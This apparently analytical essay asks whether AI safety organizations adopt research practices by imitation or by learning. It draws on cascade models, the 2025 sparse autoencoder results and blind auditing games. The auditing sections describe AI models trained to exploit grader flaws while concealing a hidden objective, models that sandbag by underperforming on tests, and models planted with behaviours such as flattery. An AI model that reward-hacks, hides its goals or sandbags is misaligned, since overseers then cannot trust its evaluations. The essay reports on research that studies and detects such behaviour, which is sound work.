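The figure also doesn't show how much the program contributed, because MATS chose people who were likely to succeed anyway. If 40 of a program's 50 fellows later worked in AI safety, and so did 30 of the 50 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the comparison would suggest that the fellowship raised the fellows' rate by at most about 20 percentage points, assuming they were at least as promising to begin with. That would still be a large effect on careers.

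Even if the whole 20-point difference is real, it is little evidence of which explanation is right, because high placement is about as likely under the institutional explanation as under the competitive one. Former fellows may get hired because they learned to do research, or because employers have come to expect a fellowship on an application. Some employers were fellows themselves and may trust people with the same background, which is how normative pressure works.

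Given the available facts, need is a reasonable explanation for the first fellowships, but the reason for the later ones remains unclear. Founders' original grant applications would help, since they were written before anyone knew how the program would turn out and might list the alternatives the founder had considered. Data on how much applicants and mentors overlap between programs would help too, although programs have good reasons to keep their applicant lists private. Organizations that considered running a fellowship and decided against it would be the hardest to find. A list of fellowships supplies the 8 and the 2 in the first row of the earlier table, but filling in the 20s requires identifying those organizations as well.

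## Telling imitation apart from learning

A founder who copies the MATS fellowship may want to train good researchers just as much as one who compares several formats first. Comparing formats takes years and money that a new nonprofit lacks, and the people who started earlier programs probably knew something about training. Copying them lets the founder use that knowledge without doing the comparison. Imitators differ from learners in responding to who else has chosen a practice rather than to evidence of what it achieves.

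### How sensible copying goes wrong

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible people can settle on the wrong choice by learning from each other's decisions. Suppose directors decide one after another whether to start a fellowship, and fellowships are equally likely to be worthwhile or a waste. Each director has a private impression that is right two times in three. She sees earlier directors' choices but not their impressions. If the evidence seems evenly balanced, she flips a coin.

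If fellowships are in fact worthwhile, the first director, who has only her own impression to go on, starts one with probability 2/3. The second director can infer her impression from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own impression agrees with hers, and flips a coin if it disagrees, because the two impressions cancel out.

| First two choices | How they come about | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
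| Both start one | Two good impressions (4/9), or good then bad and the coin favors starting (1/9) | 5/9 |
| Both decline | Two bad impressions (1/9), or bad then good and the coin favors declining (1/9) | 2/9 |
| They differ | Opposite impressions, and the coin favors the second director's own | 2/9 |

If the first two directors choose differently, their impressions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Now consider the case where both started a fellowship and the third director has a bad impression. The first director's choice favors fellowships by 2 to 1. The second director's choice is weaker evidence, because he might have had a bad impression and flipped a coin. He would follow her with probability 5/6 if fellowships are worthwhile and 2/3 if they are not, a ratio of 5 to 4. Together the two choices give odds of 2.5 to 1. The third director's bad impression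 halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favors starting a fellowship.

She would have started one whatever her impression was, so the fourth director learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 2.5 to 1 and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him, a pattern called an information cascade.

Whenever two directors in a pair differ, the process starts again, so only the first two rows of the table can end it. The group settles on the right choice 5 times for every 2 times it settles on the wrong one, so it is wrong 2 times in 7, or about 29 percent of the time. A director who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so watching others helps only slightly. If 21 directors had instead revealed their impressions and followed the majority, they would have been wrong about 6 percent of the time.

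Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after four directors is 2/9 × 2/9, or about 5 percent.

A cascade is easy to break, however, because followers' choices add no evidence. Even if 30 nonprofits run fellowships, the odds are still 2.5 to 1. One bad public test result, only as reliable as a single director's impression, would lower them to 1.25 to 1. The next director with a bad impression would then decline, and choices would again depend on private impressions. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity based on sanctions or a wish to fit in, which small shocks rarely disturb. If many nonprofits drop a practice after a modest public result, funder pressure probably was not sustaining it.

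In the model, though, directors choose once and never see how their fellowships turn out. A real director can watch her fellows for several years, so a wrong cascade should last longest where results are slow or hard to judge. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that learning from others can also combine information efficiently.

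### Copying visible successes

Directors who do see results can still draw the wrong lesson if they look mainly at the best ones. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulated organizations that respond to apparent failure by imitating successful peers. These organizations adopted and abandoned practices in fads, even when the practices added little.

Suppose each of 100 nonprofits has a 10 percent chance of an outstanding year, whatever it does, and 20 of them use a new workshop format that makes no difference. On average, two of the 20 will have an outstanding year. Directors who hear only about those two may copy the format. If 30 do, about 27 of them will have an ordinary year, and many of those will look for something else. The number of users rises from 20 to 50 and then falls, even though the format never affected results.

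This complicates any test based on abandonment, because the directors who gave up the format after a disappointing year would look like learners. But they never compared users with non-users, so their disappointment was no better evidence than the success stories had been.

Managers seem to think in roughly this way. Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, examined how managers on benchmarking teams, which study other firms' methods, described their work. The managers were trying to solve problems and improve performance, and they relied heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to firms' prestige, a factor the earlier model left out.

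The damage from imitation depends partly on how long the same organization stays on top. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) describes a computer model in which firms that start out about equal keep overtaking each other, so anyone who copies the current leader encounters many different practices. If one firm starts ahead and stays there, the others mostly copy that firm. AI safety may be closer to the second case, at least in research topics where one laboratory has far more staff and computing power than any nonprofit.

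### What organizations copy

Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study with Anne Miner, separated three kinds of copying:

- Frequency imitation is copying what many others do.
- Trait imitation is copying organizations with certain features, such as prestige or success.
- Outcome imitation is copying what seems to have worked well for others.

Haunschild and Miner tested these by looking at which investment bank the buyer hired as its adviser in each of 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. They measured a bank's outcomes by the premium its earlier clients had paid over the market price of their targets. A low premium was usually a good result.

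All three kinds of copying occurred, and each had its own effect, but firms learned from other firms' premiums only when the results were very clear. *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports that buyers sometimes hired banks with a record of high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

When buyers were more uncertain, for example about the target's value, they were more likely to choose banks that many others had used. Accounts differ on how uncertainty affected outcome imitation. The working paper found that uncertainty did not increase it. According to Stanford's release, uncertainty weakened it, and according to the abstract of Haunschild's published version, uncertainty strengthened some forms of it.

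Firms noticed only extreme premiums, even though a premium is a sum of money that anyone can compare. A fellowship's results are much harder to compare, so directors probably rely more on which formats are common and which organizations use them. Posen (2020) warns in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* that copying common practices can spread bad ones under some conditions. Research methods are a better place to look for learning because some have measurable results.

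### When a shared cause looks like influence

A researcher has to show that an organization copied others before asking which ones it copied. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls the difficulty of showing this the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

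The algebra shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. In a simplified version of the model in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), how likely a nonprofit is to work on a topic depends on the share of its group already doing so and on a circumstance that the whole group faces, such as a new grant program.

nonprofit's probability = b × group's share + c

Here b is the strength of copying and c is the direct effect of the shared circumstance. Averaging over the group puts its share on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives:

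group's share = c / (1 − b)

Suppose 60 percent of the group works on the topic. With no copying (b = 0), the grant program must account for all 60 points. If b is 0.5, a direct effect of 30 points from the program produces the same share, and if b is 0.75, 15 points is enough. Researchers could not tell these cases apart no matter how many nonprofits in the same position they surveyed.

Knowing which organizations each nonprofit watches would also help. An interpretability group may follow three company laboratories closely and ignore the nonprofit next door. Manski showed that a researcher who doesn't already know whom each group watches can't infer it from behavior alone, and so can't establish whether influence exists.

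Telling imitation apart from learning requires a factor that affects some nonprofits and not others, such as private evidence. Two nonprofits may have the same funder, read the same papers and face the same new models, yet have run different experiments. If one gets bad results with a method and drops it while the other keeps it, their shared circumstances can't explain the difference.

Manski lists two sources of evidence besides behavior: experiments and people's own statements. A foundation could run an experiment fairly cheaply by sending the results of a careful trial to half its grantees, chosen at random, a few months before publishing them. Statements are less reliable because few directors will write that they copied a famous laboratory, but a statement is useful when it describes what someone tested and what would have changed their mind.

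### Watching when organizations give up a practice

It is hard to tell why organizations adopt a promising practice, because it usually gains supporting evidence, prestige and popularity at the same time. These are more likely to diverge when the practice starts to fail. A researcher can then check whether organizations drop it after bad evidence, and whether they respond to their own evidence or only to a leading organization they admire dropping it.

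The drop rates below are illustrative. They compare nonprofits that respond only to their own results with nonprofits that respond only to the leader.

| Own results | Leader | Dropping it, if learning | Dropping it, if copying the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Stays | 10% | 10% |
| Good | Leaves | 10% | 60% |
| Bad | Stays | 60% | 10% |
| Bad | Leaves | 60% | 60% |

Only the two middle rows help distinguish learning from copying. If a nonprofit drops a method after its own tests went badly, while the leader still champions it, the evidence favors learning by 6 to 1. The evidence favors copying by the same ratio if the nonprofit drops a method that was working well just after the leader dropped it. Unfortunately, the last row is probably the most common case in practice, because leaders tend to drop a method when results are bad everywhere.

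A leader's decision to drop a method can also be evidence against the method. A director with two specialists should take notice when a laboratory with 20 gives up on a method, even if her own results look good. If learners in the second row therefore drop the method 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the evidence for copying falls from 6:1 to 2.4:1.

Leaders can abandon a method for reasons unrelated to whether it works. In the simulations in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, weak consultants crowd into a booming market and the best ones move to emptier niches. A leading research group might likewise leave a topic because too many others now work on it. A follower who took its departure as evidence that the method doesn't work would be mistaken.

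Nonprofits that copy whatever is common would keep a method through both bad results and the leader's exit, and drop it once most others had. Staff with years of training in a method may also keep using it because they know nothing else, so the new projects nonprofits start are better evidence than when they end old ones. A single field can contain all these types. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, similarly argued that processes promoting efficient innovations may coexist with those promoting inefficient ones.

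### Sparse autoencoders and the 2025 results

Research on sparse autoencoders is one of the few cases in AI safety where researchers published bad results and a prominent group stepped back from the work. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which people can't read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a very large dictionary. Researchers call these items latents and hope each stands for a recognizable concept, such as a question mark or a threat of violence. If that worked well enough, they could look inside a model for signs of deception.

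Sparse autoencoders became very popular after several groups published early papers on them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of this popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the many young researchers he was mentoring. This is one observer's opinion, but it attributes the method's spread more to trait imitation and professional networks than to results.

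In March 2025, Nanda's team published tests that went badly for the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already beat other tools at some useful task. They chose to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

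The rival tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The team scored detectors by how reliably they ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples, 1.0 on similar new ones and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

Autoencoders did worse. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar examples, where the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the numbers. These performed 0.048 worse on the unfamiliar examples but only 0.002 worse on the familiar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded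 useful information.

The method did help in one way, because the latents showed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data before the final comparison. The fix also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. They called their results disheartening but said these alone would not have changed their priorities. Other researchers had found similar problems when using autoencoders to classify text, remove a model's knowledge or steer its behavior, and there were few clear successes. The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior, but thought the field had invested somewhat too much in them.

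This looks much more like learning than copying. The team had built and released a large set of autoencoders, so it had reason to hope for a better result. Researchers on a parallel study had hoped for the same. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Each apparent advantage they found disappeared once they built a stronger rival method. The paper they describe, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), also found that simpler methods could do much of what autoencoders seemed good at, including finding flaws in datasets.

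However, the two studies are less independent than they look, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both. The studies used different tasks, so the second adds evidence about the method, but a nonprofit that responded to either could have been following the same people.

### How other researchers answered

Some replies accepted the results but disputed what followed from them. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought people who had wanted a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should change their minds a great deal. But he had always regarded autoencoders as a fancy way of grouping a model's activity, loosely linked to its internal workings, and thought even a vague understanding could be useful. On this view, the same evidence can give a nonprofit good reason to leave or to stay, depending on what it wanted from autoencoders.

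Marks described a classifier that had wrongly learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues used autoencoders to remove the gender information without needing labeled examples that isolated it. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, which made him less confident that the autoencoder technique would succeed on harder ones.

Another commenter thought the test was unfair. A linear probe learns whatever concept the people who labeled the data had in mind, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts the model uses, and the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from ours. The commenter suggested testing whether autoencoders could predict what the model would do next, such as refusing a request. That would be a fairer test of the method's original purpose, though it wouldn't help anyone who needs to detect harmful requests now.

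A moderator of the forum where the post appeared featured it, partly because it reported negative results and explained the change of direction that followed. *Methodological disaster zone* claims that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing about their methods than researchers in any other field of AI. Where people admire self-criticism, publicly dropping a method can bring legitimacy. A nonprofit that did so a month after DeepMind might have been persuaded, or might have wanted to look rigorous.

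### Who stayed and who changed course

If most groups had followed DeepMind, work on autoencoders should have shrunk quickly. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the topic that includes autoencoders, and Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* page estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on it. Model diffing, which studies what changes inside a model after further training, was one of the directions DeepMind said it would explore next. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* page lists nine outputs on model diffing and only three under "pragmatic interpretability," which applies simple tools such as probes to concrete problems.

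These counts cover the year to November 2025, so they mix work from before and after DeepMind's post. Many of the later papers must already have been under way when the post appeared. The counts show that the field did not empty out within months, but not whether fewer people started new projects.

Research on the method continued in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveyed 138 studies published up to 12 October 2026, most of them since 2024. That count covers almost three years and includes work from universities and companies as well as nonprofits, so it can't be compared with the 44 outputs to calculate a trend.

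Much of the newer work tries to repair or check the method. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which the US National Science Foundation supported, proposes a modified design. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests whether the latents affect what a model does, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looks for latents that are redundant or mix several meanings. DeepMind had recommended work on the method's limitations. Papers like these may reflect that advice, or the researchers may have reached the same conclusion independently.

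EleutherAI is the clearest case of a nonprofit adapting the method. According to Apolo's blog, a team there reported in January 2025 that transcoders were significantly easier to interpret than autoencoders. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary, but it learns to imitate what one part of the model does, whereas an autoencoder learns to rebuild the numbers it is given. EleutherAI published its own comparison about two months before DeepMind's post, so DeepMind's exit can't have prompted the change. DeepMind later included transcoders among the techniques it thought unlikely to be a breakthrough, while Anthropic used them to trace how its models reach an answer. A nonprofit that wanted to follow a prestigious laboratory could therefore have done so by either using transcoders or avoiding them.

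Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, also ran its own tests of detectors for deceptive behavior and found that linear probes did better than detectors built on autoencoders. That result gave Apollo a reason to prefer probes regardless of what DeepMind decided.

Both the modified design from June 2026 and the audit from July cite SAELens, Decode Research's software library for training and studying autoencoders. This is evidence that other researchers still rely on the library, but it doesn't show how Decode Research chooses its own projects. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers giving up hope of one true technique and starting over. That suggests expectations fell even where people kept using the tool.

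On this evidence, learning explains the documented changes better than copying a leader does, and the continued work on autoencoders counts against the idea that everyone followed DeepMind. But the reasons are known only for groups that published their own tests, and groups that run such tests are unusually likely to have changed course by learning. Nonprofits that quietly dropped autoencoders in April 2025 would be the most likely imitators, but this evidence misses them because they had nothing to publish.

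### Separating DeepMind's evidence from its example

DeepMind published its evidence against autoencoders and its decision to step back from them in the same post, so a nonprofit that stopped using autoencoders soon afterwards could have been responding to either. One way to separate the two is to look at what each group used autoencoders for. DeepMind tested them for detecting something already defined, and said they were still promising for exploring puzzling behavior. Both kinds of group saw a famous laboratory step back, but those using autoencoders for detection had strong new evidence against the method, and those using them for exploration had much less.

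Suppose there were 20 groups of each kind, and in an ordinary year 2 of each 20 would have dropped the method anyway.

| Use of the method | Usual departures | Departures after the post | Extra departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 (50 points) |
| Exploration | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 (20 points) |

If DeepMind's example affected both kinds of group equally, the 20 extra points among the explorers would be an estimate of the example's effect, and the further 30 points among the detection groups would be an estimate of the effect of its evidence. The first estimate is slightly too high, because the post also gave general reasons for pessimism that an explorer could sensibly have taken into account.

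The departing groups' next projects would also help distinguish imitation from learning. DeepMind said it planned to explore model diffing, models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. If most departing nonprofits moved to those three topics, imitation would be more likely, although reasoning models were new and important enough to attract people anyway. A group that moved to linear probes because they had outperformed its own autoencoders would seem more likely to have learned from its own results.

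A later result makes it easier to tell imitation from learning because it came more than a year after DeepMind's exit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Any nonprofit still using those designs had continued to do so after seeing DeepMind leave. If it now stopped, and its records from before the decision discussed the new result, DeepMind's example would be a poor explanation for the change.

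## Substitutes for a market test of research quality

Sparse autoencoders were unusually easy to judge because several teams had tested them against simpler tools and published the scores. Most of the work safety nonprofits do has no such scores. To find out whether better practices spread, researchers need a measure of technical performance that doesn't simply reflect who is famous or well funded. The table lists seven candidates, starting with the most independent. The costs are rough guesses, except for the blind test figure, which comes from a test that was actually run.

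| Measure | What it captures | How reputation gets in | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind test with a known answer | Whether a team or tool finds something the testers planted | Through who designs the test and who takes part | A few hundred expert hours, less if AI agents do the searching |
| Replication | Whether a result holds when others repeat the work | People choose famous results to check, and may excuse their failures | Several weeks of work per result |
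| Predictions registered in advance | Whether a group understands something well enough to foresee it | Judges may read a famous group's vague predictions generously | A few hours each, plus the wait |
| Blinded expert review | Whether specialists find the methods and reasoning sound | Reviewers guess who the authors are | About 20 expert hours per paper |
| Use by AI companies or governments | Whether the work is worth something to people outside research | Users may want a name that others trust | Interviews, if users will talk |
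| Citations | How much attention other researchers pay | People cite what they have heard of | Almost nothing |
| Grant success | Funder approval | Completely | Nothing |

The most independent measures apply to the narrowest range of research. A blind test needs someone who knows the right answer, so it can't evaluate work like treaty proposals. A policy group could still register predictions, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill or how companies will respond to it.

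### Blind tests with a planted answer

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind test in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so the test is better evidence of the value of access than of which team was best.

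*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder game. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests. Researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit FAR.AI, formed two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and could give any of them harmless quirks that might look suspicious. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

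Five models are too few to rate a team. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time (6 of 32 equally likely outcomes). At $100 an hour, the blue team's 240 hours would cost $24,000, before paying for the red team, the referee and the computing.

Once the blue team knew the answers, both teams tried further methods together, and several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warned that, with this hindsight, the results were not strong evidence that the blue team could have won using those methods. The same warning applies to any nonprofit that builds a detector while knowing which models are bad.

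People can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt it made ten guesses about the behavior, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

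With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best added tool, a helper model that wrote many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised success to 58 percent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped with a few behaviors. One technique meant to make models more honest lowered success to 22 percent, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models did not have. On the models that were hardest to audit, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone.

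Other developers have started to use the same benchmark. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a score of 59 percent for a method that trains models to describe their own learned behavior, and 53 percent for the next best method. The AuditBench paper reports 58 percent for its own best tool, so the lead is six points or one, depending on which figure is used for the rival.

Researchers could test the competitive explanation by recording scores like these now and checking in two years whether the high-scoring tools have spread to more nonprofits than the low-scoring ones. With just a dozen tools, the test would detect only a strong relationship.

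Planted faults may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model. They looked for planted quirks in 19 models using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail a blind test because the testers had damaged the model.

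### Replication and registered predictions

Wang and colleagues could recheck other teams' models because those teams had released them. When a nonprofit keeps its models or data private, replication takes longer or becomes impossible. Reputation also affects which results researchers repeat, so failures of famous results get published while obscure results that would fail stay on the record. Choosing results at random would avoid this bias. If each replication takes three weeks, one researcher could check 20 results in a little over a year.

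Agreement between studies counts for less when they share authors, as the two sparse autoencoder studies of 2025 did. Blind tests have a similar weakness because Marks co-authored the 2025 game, the sandbagging game and AuditBench, and so helped decide what several of the field's main tests measure. Sparse autoencoders, which he had defended, did poorly on AuditBench, which is somewhat reassuring.

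Predictions are cheaper than either. Before a new model comes out, a nonprofit could write down what its method will find and how confident it is. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a group gives 90 percent to each of ten predictions and six come true, its score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. It would have done better by admitting that it didn't know and answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. A group can still look good by predicting only easy things, so someone else should choose the questions.

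Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for odd behavior that nobody had planted. For example, a Google model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behavior. Some predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped in earlier games with planted behavior.

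None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never showed that one caused the other. The test was narrow because Karvonen and colleagues allowed tools that read a model's internal state but not tools that change it. Changing the state would have come close to running the experiment itself. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, so expense is no longer a strong reason to skip such tests. Marks also co-wrote this study.

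### How safety research gets reviewed

Machine learning conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers, but much safety research never goes to a conference. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers post preprints or publish first on LessWrong, a public forum. Readers there often respond quickly and in detail, but they can see who wrote the post. The more selective AI Alignment Forum requires people to earn existing members' trust before their work can be reviewed there, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

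Critics call the field insular. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Another group has compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to the study of language in apes 50 years ago. They worry that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expect dangerous AI, will read too much into ambiguous behavior. The publication Transformer adds that funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings, where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Transformer has ties to the field itself, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research Transformer criticizes.

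The usual reply is that traditional review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. The reviews can also be poor, since some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do the reviewing.

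Speed is a good reason not to wait for a conference, but it isn't the only reason researchers give. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in traditional venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and none of them wanted to publish there. Only the lack of time has much to do with speed. The first reason is close to what the critics mean by insularity.

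Blind review can also be quick. A foundation could remove the names from 30 recent reports and pay three specialists per report to spend seven hours each reviewing it, with a two-week deadline. The reviews would take 630 hours in total and cost $63,000 at $100 an hour. If other specialists scored the same reports with the names left on, the foundation could measure how much reputation affects the scores.

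| Average score out of 10 | Names shown | Names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous groups | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Obscure groups | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, hiding the groups' names removes three quarters of the famous groups' lead. The share due to names could be even higher, because reviewers in a small field will recognize some of the work anyway. But part of the lost lead may have been deserved, because reviewers can't check every line of code, and a group's record of careful work is evidence about the rest.

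Citations also depend on reputation, since readers know who wrote a paper. They measure attention, and a famous group gets attention for weak papers as well as good ones. Placement rates for former fellows can reflect a program's reputation too, and grant success shows only that funders approved.

### What a funder could learn from its own decisions

Foundations have evidence nobody else has, because they know which proposals they rejected. Suppose a foundation scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that score at least 70. Two years later, it pays outsiders to check whether each project produced a result another team could reproduce.

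| Projects | Share with a reproducible result |
| --- | --- |
| All funded | 60% |
| All rejected | 20% |
| Just above the cutoff (70–72) | 45% |
| Just below the cutoff (67–69) | 30% |

The 40-point gap between funded and rejected projects reflects both the foundation's judgement and the effect of its money. Projects just above and just below the cutoff were about equally promising, so the 15-point gap between them mostly reflects the money. If money helps all projects by the same amount, the other 25 points reflect the foundation's ability to recognize good work. That would support the view that expert funders can partly substitute for a market test.

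The comparison fails if grantmakers raise their favorites' scores from 69 to 70. It also understates the effect of money when rejected projects find another funder. If four in ten do, a true effect of 15 points would be measured as 9. The comparison can't be made at a foundation that decides case by case without scores, because there is no cutoff.

Funding near-ties at random solves the nudging problem because grantmakers can't pick favorites. A wider lottery could also test the foundation's judgement. Suppose it funded a random half of all proposals that scored between 60 and 80. It could then compare the funded projects that had scored near 80 with those that had scored near 60. Since both groups got money, any remaining difference in results would be due to what the grantmakers had seen in the proposals. The drawback is that the foundation would knowingly turn down some projects it liked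 and fund others it liked less.

The number of grants is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a grant raises a project's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent, which would be a large effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the foundation needs roughly this many projects in each group:

number per group = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

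| Funded and unfunded projects | Chance of detecting the effect |
| --- | --- |
| 10 of each | 15% |
| 20 of each | 26% |
| 40 of each | 46% |
| 90 of each | 80% |

A foundation with 20 near-ties a year, half of them funded, would need nine years. If it stopped after one year, it would probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that its grants make no difference. A positive result could also mislead it. With ten projects in each group, only a gap of about 40 points would count as significant, so any significant result would overstate the effect at least twofold. Several foundations could pool their near-ties, as long as they measured success the same way.

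By the same arithmetic, each team in a blind test would have to examine about 90 models to distinguish a team that judges 70 percent of them correctly from one that judges half correctly.

### Whether users of model evaluations want findings or names

AI companies and governments use evaluations of AI models, which makes them the closest thing the field has to customers. They might want accurate findings, because a dangerous model could harm them too. Or they might want a respected evaluator's name to show regulators and the public. Competition for their business would reward technical performance in the first case and legitimacy in the second.

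The companies' statements fit both motives. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-like access, and it asked evaluators for expertise and independence. Expertise helps an evaluator find the truth. Independence does too, since a dependent evaluator may keep quiet about bad news, but it also gives outsiders more reason to trust the evaluator. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that had surveyed AI companies, that METR, Apollo Research and others added "an additional layer of validation."

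The amount of access and time the companies give is better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first assessment under the new arrangement took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks at Anthropic and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, so there is no price to indicate how much Anthropic valued the work. But Anthropic's secrets and its employees' time are valuable, and a company that wanted only METR's name on an assessment could have offered less.

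OpenAI announced its own program a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

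OpenAI's use of Goodfire, an interpretability company and the fourth assessor, is the clearest case of a user wanting an assessor's findings. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its results to make their models safer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Buying an evaluator destroys the value of its independent reputation, so OpenAI must have wanted what Goodfire can do. However, Goodfire is not a nonprofit, and its tools have commercial uses beyond safety.

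Critics have focused on the limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

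An evaluator who can't see the training data will make more mistakes, so a company that restricts access probably cares less about accuracy. Limits on publication make the findings less convincing to outsiders without making them less accurate for the company, which is an odd choice for a company that wants only credibility. A desire to protect trade secrets explains limits on publication better than a desire for accuracy or credibility.

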